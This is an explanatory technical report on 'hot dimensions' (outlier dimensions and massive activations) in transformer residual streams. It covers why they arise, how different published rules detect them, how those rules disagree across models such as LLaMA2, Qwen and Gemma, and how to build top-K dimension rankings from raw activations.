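# Hot dimensions in transformer residual streams: how to find them and test their overlap against chance

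## What a hot dimension is and why it is unexpected

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models, keeps a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word it processes. After training, a few places in that list hold values tens, hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. "Hot dimension" is an informal name for such a place. The term is precise only when a measure of activation is stated, and a dimension is then hot if it ranks among the largest by that measure. Published work mostly uses other names, such as outlier dimension, outlier feature, rogue dimension and massive activation, and their definitions differ.

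Hot dimensions are common. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a handful of dimensions one to two orders of magnitude above the median in every transformer examined. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues described the most extreme variety as pervasive and set out to explain how a token develops it.

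### One vector per token

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update, also d numbers long, and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. For the Llama family of models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update as

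$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

where $h_i$ is a token's vector before block i, $F_i$ is the block, and RMSNorm is a rescaling step that matters further on.

The hidden size d is the same at every layer. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla) gives 2,560 for Qwen 3.5-4B, 4,096 for Mistral 7B and 5,120 for Qwen3-32B. Each of the d places is a dimension, and its number is the dimension index. Index 1415 refers to the same place at every token and every layer of a given model. A dimension is not a neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term "neuron" for a value that has just gone through an element-wise nonlinear function inside a feed-forward block.

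The raw data for any study of hot dimensions is a table of activations indexed by layer, token and dimension. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, so a text of 4,096 tokens yields about 537 million activations, counting one vector per token after each layer. A claim that a dimension is hot is a claim about a column of this table, which holds that dimension's values at one layer for every token.

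Large values also tend to persist because each block adds its output to the residual stream. In the models that Sun and colleagues traced in 2026, one or two early blocks add extreme values to a few dimensions. The blocks that follow typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those dimensions, so the extreme values last through most of the network, until late blocks add values of roughly equal size and opposite sign.

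### The rotation argument

Nothing in this design obviously favours one dimension over another. A block takes in the residual stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and it puts its result back through another weight matrix. Write a token's vector as a row x, the input matrix as W and the output matrix as V. Now choose any rotation R, a matrix that preserves lengths and satisfies $RR^\top = I$. Store xR in place of x, replace every W by $R^\top W$, and replace every V by VR. Since

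$$(xR)(R^\top W) = xW,$$

every block receives exactly the numbers it received before, and its output lands in the rotated stream in the right place. With the same treatment for the embedding table and the final output matrix, the model computes the same function while every coordinate of its residual stream has changed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues put this by saying that the residual stream has no "privileged basis". Neurons are different, because a function that acts on each number separately gives different results if one rotates its input first.

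If the coordinates are arbitrary, we have no reason to expect a large feature (anything the model represents as a direction in the stream) to line up with one of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, expect the feature to contribute roughly 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates. With d = 4,096, a feature of size 2,622 would put about 2,622/64 ≈ 41 in each coordinate if it spread evenly. A random rotation spreads it almost that evenly. According to Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey of low-precision methods, the ratio of the largest coordinate to the typical one grows with √(log d) after a random rotation, compared with √d for a single spike. For d = 4,096, those ratios are roughly 4 and 64.

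*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists activations as large as 2,622 in a hidden state of LLaMA2-7B. That value sits in a single coordinate, while the median magnitude in the same hidden state is 0.2.

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues tested whether the algebra holds in practice, where, for instance, computers round their numbers. They used a small model, with the normalization simplified to treat all directions alike, and multiplied random rotations into every weight matrix. The test loss, initially about 3.02, changed by less than it does when the model is retrained from another random seed. So the model worked equally well in other coordinates. Yet in the coordinates that training had produced, a typical layer of their reference model had 20 to 60 dimensions, out of 1,280, with at least one value above 6 in magnitude, a threshold that picked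 out the extreme tails.

Something in training must therefore break the symmetry. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes the stream as having no rotational preference until training creates one. The leading candidate explanation is the Adam optimizer, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

### What normalization changes

The argument above left out normalization. Before a block multiplies the stream by its weights, a normalization layer rescales it in a way that can depend on the coordinates. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each by its own learned gain and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and the gains treat each coordinate differently. RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen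 models use, drops the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square, which depends only on the vector's length and so does not change under rotation. *ARO* (2026) therefore states that the rotational symmetry is exact for an RMSNorm transformer, provided that all the matrices are rotated together. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) describes the same freedom in the language of particle physics, as a redundancy in how one writes the model down, and adds that the usual way of writing transformers removes only part of this redundancy.

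Only the learned gains still restrict how the residual stream can be rotated. Multiplying them into the weight matrix that follows removes this restriction and leaves the function unchanged, but most models keep the gains separate. For that case, *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that if no two coordinates share the same gains throughout the network, the only rotations or reflections that leave an RMSNorm model intact are those that reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. In a LayerNorm model, one can reorder the coordinates but must flip either all of the signs or none.

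This narrower freedom still makes a dimension's index an arbitrary label, so two models that behave identically may number every dimension differently. Reordering the coordinates leaves a hot dimension exactly as hot but changes its index, whereas a general rotation would spread it across many coordinates until little stood out. In Sweeney's example, coordinate 17 of one model can be minus coordinate 203 of another while the two compute the same function. When Sweeney relabelled a model in this way and converted its steering vectors (directions added to the stream to change behaviour) to match, the vectors' effects stayed the same to within 0.0001, but the overlap between the top-10 coordinate lists before and after fell to zero.

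Normalization makes the rotation argument inexact, but it does not seem to explain why some dimensions are hot. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah trained a model without the mean subtraction and with one shared gain instead of one per coordinate. The model performed as well as the original, and its activations were as heavy-tailed or slightly more so.

### Two phenomena under one name

The informal name "hot dimension" covers two patterns that look alike when dimensions are ranked but are quite different in the table of activations. An outlier dimension has extreme values for many or most tokens. A massive activation is a single huge value in one dimension at one of a few tokens, often the first token of the text, and that dimension's values at other tokens can be unremarkable.

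Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) made the first pattern widely known in *LLM.int8()*. In transformers with about 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 outlier values per sequence, all in 6 dimensions. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight models with hidden sizes from 3,584 to 5,120. They counted only dimensions that were extreme for at least half of 50,000 inputs, and found between 4 (in opt-13b) and 38 (in qwen-14b) per model. Most of these dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers.

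Massive activations are rarer and larger. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found them only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break, which makes four values at most. In the hidden state where the largest magnitude was 2,622, the next three were 1,547, 802 and 477, and the tenth was 46. The content of the first token hardly matters. Sun and colleagues (2026) tried every item in the vocabulary as the first token in seven models, and in each model more than 98% of the items produced massive activations. Massive activations occur in the middle of the network. Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layer, where they found their outlier dimensions.

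The best evidence that outlier features and massive activations are separate comes from looking for both in the same model. In 2024, Sun and colleagues applied a version of the Dettmers rule and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None was a dimension with massive activations. These are only two models from one family, but engineers who compress models make a similar distinction. *G$^2$PTQ* (2026) reviews outlier channels and extreme tokens as two categories with different remedies.

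The distinction can also make published numbers hard to compare. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum activation of around 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B. The Llama figure is low enough to suggest that the model has no massive activations, even though it is among the seven models in which nearly every vocabulary item spikes in first position. Both results could be right, since a sample includes a massive activation only if it includes the token carrying it.

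### Why researchers measure them

Much of the interest in hot dimensions is practical, because they make it harder to store and multiply a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and time. A common 8-bit scheme divides the range of a group of values into steps of 1/127 of its largest magnitude. If the largest value is 2, each step is about 0.016. If one outlier raises it to 60, each step is about 0.47, and every value with a magnitude below roughly 0.24 becomes zero. Dettmers and colleagues avoided this by computing the few outlier dimensions in 16 bits and the remaining 99.9% in 8. Jokar reports that most competitive research methods for 4 bits begin with a transformation, such as a rotation, that flattens the outliers without changing the layer's output. These methods apply the rotation argument, and they complicate comparisons between lists of hot dimensions, since a model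 released in rotated form can have quite different hot dimensions from its original, or no clear ones. Large activations can cause problems even at 16 bits. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Gemma-3 exceeded 65,536, the limit of the float16 format, and became infinities.

Hot dimensions also distort measures of similarity. Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two vectors, is a sum with one term per dimension, so one very large coordinate can determine the result. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that in some late layers of XLNet, an early language model, a single dimension contributed over 99% of the expected similarity between random tokens. The problem persists in newer models. Across nineteen text encoders, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) found that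 the share of variance in the dominant dimension predicted how much other measures improved on cosine, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes from its internal numbers, so it matters whether single coordinates mean anything. Nalagatla argues that they do, and detects 175 categories of word in four language models by counting the signs of selected dimensions, with no further training. If that is right, the hottest coordinates are an obvious place to start. Researchers still dispute whether these coordinates are necessary for the model's computation or a by-product of the architecture. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested whether the outliers would go away if small models had a separate, protected stream for their final answer, and found that the outliers formed again inside that stream.

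Vemula's results also include three models with 290 million parameters each that shared their training data and optimizer but differed in architecture. Their most prominent dimensions were 828, 550 and 22. Because an index is just a label, we would expect the models to differ in this way, and a match would need explaining. But longer lists are more likely to share an index by chance. If someone ranks the dimensions of two models with a hidden size of 4,096, keeps the top 20 of each, and finds one or two indices on both lists, they need to compare that overlap with what chance would produce before treating it as a finding.

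## Rules for calling a dimension an outlier

To compare the hot dimensions of two models, researchers need a rule for selecting those dimensions from each model's activations. Several rules have appeared since 2021, and they differ in the data they use and in their thresholds for "large". In the formulas below, $x_{l,t,j}$ is the activation at layer $l$, token $t$ and dimension $j$, in a model with $L$ layers and hidden size $d$ that processes $T$ tokens.

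### Extreme normalization weights

The oldest of these rules needs no text at all. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, studied BERT and its relatives, an older kind of transformer that fills in masked words. Each layer of these models ends with LayerNorm, whose gain γ and bias β set the scale and offset of every dimension. A dimension j is an outlier if both weights lie far from the layer's average,

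$$|\gamma_{l,j}-\bar\gamma_l|\ge 3\,\sigma(\gamma_l)\quad\text{and}\quad|\beta_{l,j}-\bar\beta_l|\ge 3\,\sigma(\beta_l),$$

in at least half of the layers. The bar and σ stand for the mean and standard deviation over the d dimensions of one layer. In BERT-base, which has 768 dimensions, the rule returns 308 and 381. Judging by how many weights the team went on to disable, it found two or three outlier dimensions in each of six models.

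Kovaleva and colleagues loosened their thresholds for some models. For BERT-large, they required only a third of the layers instead of half, and for RoBERTa they lowered the cutoff from three standard deviations to two. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, noted that the definition was not entirely formal. They added the condition that removing the dimension must also do at least five times more damage to accuracy on a representative task, because some dimensions with extreme weights turned out to matter little. This condition makes the list more interesting but less useful as a measurement, since a list that excludes harmless dimensions by definition can't be used to test whether outliers are harmful.

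The weight rule works poorly on current language models. Many of them use RMSNorm, which has no bias, so half of the test cannot be applied. A large gain also no longer indicates a hot dimension. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that the gains at persistently hot dimensions are far below average, for example 0.006 against a mean of 1. The difference probably comes from where the normalization sits. In BERT it is the last step of a layer, so a large gain enlarges the layer's output. In most newer models it acts on a copy of the residual stream before a block uses it, so a tiny gain shrinks the hot dimension in the block's input.

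### Magnitude above 6 in enough places

In 2022 Dettmers and colleagues based their rule on activations instead. Their wording leaves some room for interpretation, but on one reading dimension j is an outlier if

$$\frac{\#\{l:\max_t|x_{l,t,j}|\ge 6\}}{L}\ge 0.25\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\#\{(l,t):|x_{l,t,j}|\ge 6\}}{LT}\ge 0.06,$$

where # counts the members of a set. In words, the dimension must reach a magnitude of 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at no fewer than 6% of the token positions.

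The team chose all three numbers empirically. They chose 6 because their 8-bit models stopped losing accuracy once they kept every dimension with a value that large in 16 bits. They set the 25% and the 6% so that the rule would return exactly one dimension in their smallest model (125 million parameters). The exact percentages matter less in larger models. At about 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers affected every layer and around 75% of token positions, far above either cut-off. The rule returned at most 7 dimensions in any model up to 13 billion parameters.

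More dimensions count as outliers without the two coverage conditions. The LLM.int8() software itself omits them and treats a dimension as an outlier if even one of its values exceeds 6. Elhage and colleagues also counted dimensions this way, which is probably much of the reason they found 20 to 60 outliers in a typical layer of a model with only 200 million parameters.

The effect of the threshold also depends on where in the model one applies it. Dettmers and colleagues were interested in the inputs to the large matrix multiplications. In models that normalize before each block, most of these inputs have just been normalized, so their typical size is about 1 before the gain, and a value of 6 is clearly unusual. The scale of the raw residual stream varies enormously between models, so a value of 6 there can be extreme or ordinary.

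The rule's coverage conditions exclude dimensions that are very large at only a few tokens. They also exclude dimensions that become hot late in the model. In a 40-layer model, a dimension that exceeds 6 only in the last layer does so in 2.5% of the layers, which is too few to meet the rule.

### Magnitude above 100 and 1,000 times the median

The 2024 definition of a massive activation by Sun and colleagues applies to single values. An entry of the table qualifies if

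$$|x_{l,t,j}|>100\quad\text{and}\quad|x_{l,t,j}|\gtrsim 1000\cdot\operatorname{median}_{t',j'}|x_{l,t',j'}|,$$

where the median runs over the hidden state at that layer. The authors call the definition loose, and allow a value to be "at least or around" 1,000 times the median. The rule returns entries, and the list of dimensions follows by noting the columns in which those entries fall.

In LLaMA2-7B the median magnitude is 0.2, so the second condition requires a value of around 200. The four largest values, from 2,622 down to 477, pass it. The fifth, 157, is more than 100 but fails the second condition because it is only about 785 times the median. The four that pass are all in dimensions 1415 and 2533 and form two pairs with nearly the same ratio (2,622/1,547 is 1.69 and 802/477 is 1.68). If each pair belongs to one token, this fits Sun and colleagues' 2026 observation that such dimensions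 keep almost fixed proportions across spiking tokens.

Massive activations are stable in location and size. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Over 100 texts, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141. In LLaMA2-13B, they occur in dimensions 2100 and 4743, at the first token only. The two largest values are 1,264 and 781, and the third is 51, so hardly any values lie near the threshold. In Mixtral-8x7B, they occur in dimensions 2070 and 3398 and reach 7,100. They also occur at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of" in that model.

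The result can depend on whether the text starts with a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before the first word in many models' input. The 2024 study initially left this token out. Adding it back did not change the locations in the two LLaMA2 models, but in Mixtral some massive activations moved to the token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* therefore tested every model with and without the token. It turned the definition into a yes-or-no test for a whole model by comparing the largest magnitude with the median. With the token included, it found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B.

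This rule misses dimensions whose values are large at every token but below its threshold. In LLaMA2-7B, it would miss a dimension with a value of 50 at every token, even though 50 is 250 times the median.

### A typical value in the top 1%

Macocco and colleagues designed their rule for dimensions that are extreme most of the time. They pool the magnitudes of all dimensions and all inputs at one layer, and find the value $Q_{0.99}$ that separates off the top 1%. Dimension j is an outlier if

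$$\operatorname{median}_t|x_{l,t,j}|\ge Q_{0.99},$$

so at least half of its values must be in the top 1% of the layer. Here t runs over 50,000 passages from Wikipedia, each 100 words long, and each passage supplies one vector, from the point where the model has to predict the next word.

Because the rule has no absolute threshold, multiplying every activation in a layer by ten would not change which dimensions it selects. This makes it better suited to comparing models than a fixed cut-off of 6 or 100. The rule also limits how many dimensions can qualify. At least half of an outlier dimension's values must fall within a set containing only 1% of all values, so at most 2% of dimensions can be outliers, or 102 for a hidden size of 5,120.

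In the last layer, the rule finds 38 outlier dimensions in qwen-14b, 36 in pythia-12b, 28 in mistral-7b, 24 in olmo2-13b, 23 in stable-12b, 12 in llama-8b, 6 in gemma-9b and 4 in opt-13b. The models with the fewest outlier dimensions have the most extreme ones. In opt-13b, the four dimensions average 29 standard deviations above the layer's mean magnitude, compared with about 9 for the 38 in qwen-14b.

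Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so a list from the last layer does not describe the rest of the model. The rule also cannot detect a dimension that is extreme for 40% of inputs, or one that spikes only at the first token. No rule could detect first-token spikes here, because every input vector comes from the end of a passage.

### Variance and kurtosis

Other researchers define outliers by how much a dimension varies. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, call dimension j an outlier if

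$$\operatorname{Var}_t(x_{t,j})\ge 5\cdot\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\operatorname{Var}_t(x_{t,k}),$$

that is, if its variance is at least five times the average over all dimensions. They applied the rule to one vector per sentence, in eight small models that they had fine-tuned on five tasks with four random seeds each. Over all of these versions, the rule returned 62 different dimensions for BERT and 64 for RoBERTa, but only 8 for GPT-2 and 4 for Pythia-70M.

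GPT-2 has few outliers by the variance rule, but its largest variance was 3,512, compared with 4.87 for BERT. With 768 dimensions, that one dimension raises the average variance by about 4.6 and the threshold by about 23, so a dimension as variable as BERT's most extreme one would fall far below the threshold in GPT-2. One very hot dimension can therefore keep many milder ones from qualifying. The rule also misses any dimension that is large but steady, since a coordinate fixed at 60 has a variance of zero.

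Kurtosis does not identify dimensions at all. It measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, and so describes a whole layer with one number. For a single token, *From Attention to Activation* (2024) computes it over the d dimensions as

$$\kappa_{l,t}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j(x_{l,t,j}-\mu_{l,t})^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j(x_{l,t,j}-\mu_{l,t})^2\right)^2},$$

where $\mu_{l,t}$ is the mean of the token's d values. A normal distribution gives 3. Elhage and colleagues proposed this as a test of the rotation argument that needs no threshold. If every feature pointed in a random direction, each token's coordinates would look like draws from a normal distribution, and the average kurtosis should be 3. In their trained model it was far higher, and after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3. The test works in one direction only. A value above 3 shows that the coordinates are special, but a value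 of 3 does not show that they are arbitrary.

A massive activation pushes a token's kurtosis close to its maximum, which is about d. If the values 2,622 and 1,547 in LLaMA2-7B belong to the same token, and everything else in its vector is negligible by comparison, then

$$\kappa\approx 4096\cdot\frac{2622^4+1547^4}{(2622^2+1547^2)^2}\approx 2{,}500.$$

But in an average over a text of 4,096 tokens, one such token adds only about 0.6, so a model with very large spikes at two tokens can still have an unremarkable average.

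He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, reverse the order of these steps. They first compute each dimension's root mean square over all tokens, $s_j$, and then take

$$\operatorname{Kurt}=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

This equals 1 if all dimensions are equally large and approaches d if one dominates. A single spike remains visible because the values are squared before they are averaged. He and colleagues also use a simpler measure, which divides the largest magnitude in each token's vector by the median and averages the result over tokens. They report that the two measures are highly correlated.

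*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a study of training in 4-bit arithmetic, uses another version, excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution gives 0. "No outliers" can thus correspond to 0, 1 or 3, depending on the paper. The study also found that small blocks of values can have heavy tails even when the kurtosis of the whole layer is moderate. At step 400 of training, the outliers were brief spikes that moved around, but by step 15,000 they had settled into fixed places that the paper calls "hot channels". Kurtosis on its own would not reveal that change, because reordering the dimensions doesn't alter its value. It can help show whether a layer has outliers worth ranking, but it cannot identify which dimensions they are in.

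### Ten dimensions or two

In LLaMA2-7B, the Sun rule returns 2 dimensions and the Dettmers rule returns 10, with none in common. In that comparison, a dimension had to meet the Dettmers conditions in more than 90 of 100 texts to count as an outlier.

Dimension 1415 is not on the Dettmers list because it exceeds 6 at too few tokens. The texts were 4,096 tokens long, so a dimension had to exceed 6 at about 246 tokens, and the massive activations occur at two. The size of the values has little to do with the disagreement, since normalization would reduce the value of 2,622 to about 55 before the gain, which is still far above 6. Conversely, a dimension with values of 10 or 20 at most tokens easily meets the Dettmers conditions but never gets near 200.

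The two kinds of dimension can coincide. Qiu and colleagues ranked the dimensions of four recent models by mean magnitude over all tokens, layers and inputs. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, the first token has values above 1,000 in dimensions 1423 and 1806, and dimension 1423 is also consistently large at most other tokens. The separation found in the two LLaMA2 models therefore does not follow from the definitions.

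The next table collects cases in which two rules give different pictures of one model.

| Model | One rule | Another rule |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Massive activations: 2 dimensions | Above 6 with coverage: 10 dimensions, none shared |
| LLaMA2-13B | Massive activations: 2 dimensions | Above 6 with coverage: 25 dimensions, none shared |
| BERT | Extreme weights: 2 dimensions | Variance: 62 dimensions over 20 fine-tuned versions |
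| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Massive activations: 1423 and 1806 | Mean magnitude: 1423 stands out |
| Qwen3-Next | Massive activations: none | Mean magnitude: 1572 stands out |

The claims that LLaMA2-7B has two hot dimensions and that it has ten are therefore both true, but neither can be checked without a rule. One person could say that Qwen3-Next has no hot dimensions because its largest activation is only 38.5, while another could point to dimension 1572 because it is larger than all the others across tokens. An example of a testable claim is that in the output of layer 15 of LLaMA2-7B, on texts without a beginning-of-sequence token, dimensions 1415 and 2533 contain values above 100 and above 1,000 times the layer's median.

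Citing an earlier paper does not always specify the rule, because definitions change between papers. Rudman and colleagues present their variance rule as following Kovaleva and colleagues, although the earlier work looked at normalization weights. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, describe the Dettmers threshold as six standard deviations, but it is an absolute magnitude of 6.0. The two thresholds agree only where the values have a standard deviation of 1.

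The meaning of "massive activation" has also broadened. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, use the term for values in video generators that often exceed 50 times the mean. Each of their models typically has one dominant dimension, which is an outlier dimension in this report's terminology because it is large nearly everywhere. Early in the generation of a video, that dimension's values at the edges of a frame are only about 1.1 times those in the interior.

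### Maximum activations in the models of 2026

The rules above come from work on models released up to about 2024. To test how well the earlier findings hold for newer models, Chen and colleagues ran 27 newer open checkpoints on the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens in total. Their main analysis covers 24 of these checkpoints, from eight model families. In 22 of the 24, the largest activation was in the residual stream. Its size varied across checkpoints by a factor of several thousand, as this selection shows.

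| Checkpoint | Largest value | Median for the same token | Ratio | Passes the Sun rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.0 | 2,600 | Yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 | 2,600 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,800 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.4 | 280 | No |
| Gemma 2 27B | 157,696 | 122 | 1,300 | Yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 | Yes |
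| GPT-OSS-20B | 43,008 | 5.9 | 7,200 | Yes |

Twenty of the 24 checkpoints pass the Sun rule, so massive activations are still common. Three of the four that fail belong to the Qwen3.5 family, whose activations are small overall. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fails for a different reason, which depends on the median used in the test. Chen and colleagues compared each value with the median of its own token's vector, whereas the 2024 definition used the median of the hidden state across all tokens. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they also list 1.37 as the boundary of the top 10% of magnitudes. Since this is below the token's median of 13.9, it must describe a wider pool of values. The median of that pool is at most 1.37, so the largest activation is at least 5,800 times the median. The model would therefore probably pass under the original definition.

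A fixed threshold of 6 does not work on the raw residual stream. In Gemma 2 27B, at the token with the largest value, half of all dimensions have magnitudes of 122 or more, so a dimension would need to be far above 6 to stand out.

Model size explains only some of the variation. Within a family, larger models usually have larger maxima, although Gemma 2 9B peaks below Gemma 2 2B. Differences between generations can be greater. At similar sizes, the maxima rose from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and then fell sharply in Qwen3.5. They also rose from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. Architecture seems to matter too. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and its maximum is 23 times lower than that of the conventional Qwen3-32B. A similar pair in the Qwen3.5 family differs by a factor of 14. Chen and colleagues do not claim that architecture is the cause, because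 there are only two pairs and the models may have been trained differently.

Further training changed the maxima much less. Across four checkpoints of Ling-mini, the largest activation rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. Instruction tuning left the maximum unchanged in Qwen2.5-1.5B and lowered it from 30,848 to 22,144 in Qwen2.5-32B.

The surveys disagree about GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family. Qiu and colleagues report that massive activations disappear in these models, and explain that a learned bias in the attention makes them unnecessary. Chen and colleagues measured values above 40,000 in GPT-OSS-20B. The two teams used different texts, and Qiu and colleagues plotted values averaged over all layers. Averaging is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Chen and colleagues found that the large values persist through many layers. For now, it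 would be unwise to cite GPT-OSS as an example of a model with or without massive activations.

The size of the largest activation also depends on the attention design. Full attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead, and hybrid models alternate between the two. Qiu and colleagues trained models of each type with 2 billion parameters. The largest activation was about 6,000 with full attention, 1,800 in a hybrid and 510 with linear attention alone. Adding a learned gate to the output of attention reduced the full-attention figure to 2,800 and the hybrid figure to 1,100. According to Qiu and colleagues, the linear-attention model no longer had massive activations, but it still had dimensions that were large at most tokens.

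Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* that massive activations in hybrids also rise and fall with depth, peaking just before each full-attention layer. In models with one full-attention layer in every twelve, this held for at least 99.4% of the cases they examined, across five kinds of linear attention and two model sizes. When they trained small models with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late position, the spike moved with that layer. This is good evidence that the placement of full attention determines where the spikes form.

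Between the spikes, the values fall further when the full-attention layers are more widely spaced. In a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters, the layers in between retained on average 18% of the height of the neighbouring spikes when one layer in twelve used full attention, and 78% when one in three did. The pattern recurred in 12 public checkpoints with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. In such models, whether a rule finds any outliers can depend on the choice of layer. For example, if a 24-layer model has two full-attention layers, the spikes may be confined to the two layers before them. These make up 8% of the layers, while the Dettmers rule requires 25%.

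Qwen3.5 is one of these hybrids, with a gated full-attention layer after every three linear ones. Su and colleagues found spikes and the plateaus between them in its checkpoints, but three of those checkpoints fail the Sun rule in the survey of maximum activations. These results are compatible because Su and colleagues traced the shape of the values through the layers, while the survey applied a threshold. Using that threshold to compare Qwen3.5-9B with Gemma 3 would leave no dimensions to compare. Taking a fixed number of the largest dimensions from each model avoids this problem, but it returns that many even when none stand out.

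## From raw activations to a top-K list

A ranking needs one score per dimension, but a model produces a separate value for every layer and token. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so 64 texts of 512 tokens yield about 1.2 million values for each of its 2,560 dimensions. Turning these values into a top-K list takes seven steps:

1. Choose the texts, and decide which of their tokens to include.
2. Run the model and record the residual stream at the same point in every layer.
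3. Take the absolute value of each activation.
4. Pool over tokens, for example by averaging, to get one score per dimension and layer.
5. Pool over layers to get one score per dimension.
6. Rank the dimensions by score.
7. Keep the K dimensions with the highest scores.

If both pooling steps use the mean, the score of dimension j is

$$s_j=\frac{1}{LT}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|x_{l,t,j}|.$$

This is the simplest version. Researchers have used alternatives at almost every step, and some of them change which dimension comes first.

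### Texts and tokens

The choice of tokens can determine whether the data contain any massive activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* ran whole sentences through its models but recorded activations only at selected nouns, verbs and adjectives. Llama-3-8B's tokenizer normally puts a beginning-of-sequence token before the first word, so none of the recorded words would have been in first position. Qwen2.5's tokenizer adds no such token, so a noun at the start of a sentence can be recorded in first position. This probably explains why the study found far larger values in Qwen2.5-1.5B than in Llama-3-8B.

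Filler tokens, which software often adds to short texts to make them the same length for processing together, can cause the opposite problem. In their 2023 forum post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, StefanHex and TurnTrout reported that the residual stream behaved irregularly at padding and beginning-of-sequence positions, and they left the beginning-of-sequence token out of their averages. The analysis should always exclude padding, because it is not part of the text. Whether to include the first token depends on which kind of hot dimension one is looking for.

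### Where to record

The usual recording point is just after a layer has added its output to the residual stream, as in *From Attention to Activation*. Some tools also make it easy to record only what a block adds, which is a different quantity. Sun and colleagues numbered the attention and feed-forward blocks of Llama 2 7B from 1 to 64 and found that block 4 creates the massive activations and block 62 cancels them. The extreme values are therefore present in the residual stream after 58 of the 64 blocks, but in the outputs of only two. Recording block outputs by mistake would make the same spike about 29 times smaller in an average over all blocks.

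The top-K list also depends on the choice of layer. In Qwen3 8B, the massive activations first appear in block 14, the feed-forward block of layer 7. A recording after layer 5 would therefore include them in Llama 2 7B but not in Qwen3 8B, although layer 5 is about 15% of the way through both models.

The final normalization can change the top-K list for the last layer. For many models, the last entry in the hidden states returned by Hugging Face's Transformers library has already gone through this normalization, while the earlier entries have not. Macocco and colleagues present evidence that high weights and biases in the final normalization help create the outlier dimensions they find in the last layer, so a list made from activations just before it could be different.

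### Pooling over tokens

Suppose we look at one layer's activations on a 512-token text. Dimension A has a value of 2,600 at the first token and 0.2 at every other token. Dimension B has a value of 4 at every token. A is a massive activation and B is a mild outlier dimension. Which one ranks higher depends on how we pool the values across tokens.

| Score | Dimension A | Dimension B | Ranked first |
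|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3 | 4 | A |
| Median | 0.2 | 4 | B |
| Mean without the first token | 0.2 | 4 | B |
| Root mean square | 115 | 4 | A |
| Maximum | 2,600 | 4 | A |
| Variance over tokens | 13,200 | 0 | A |

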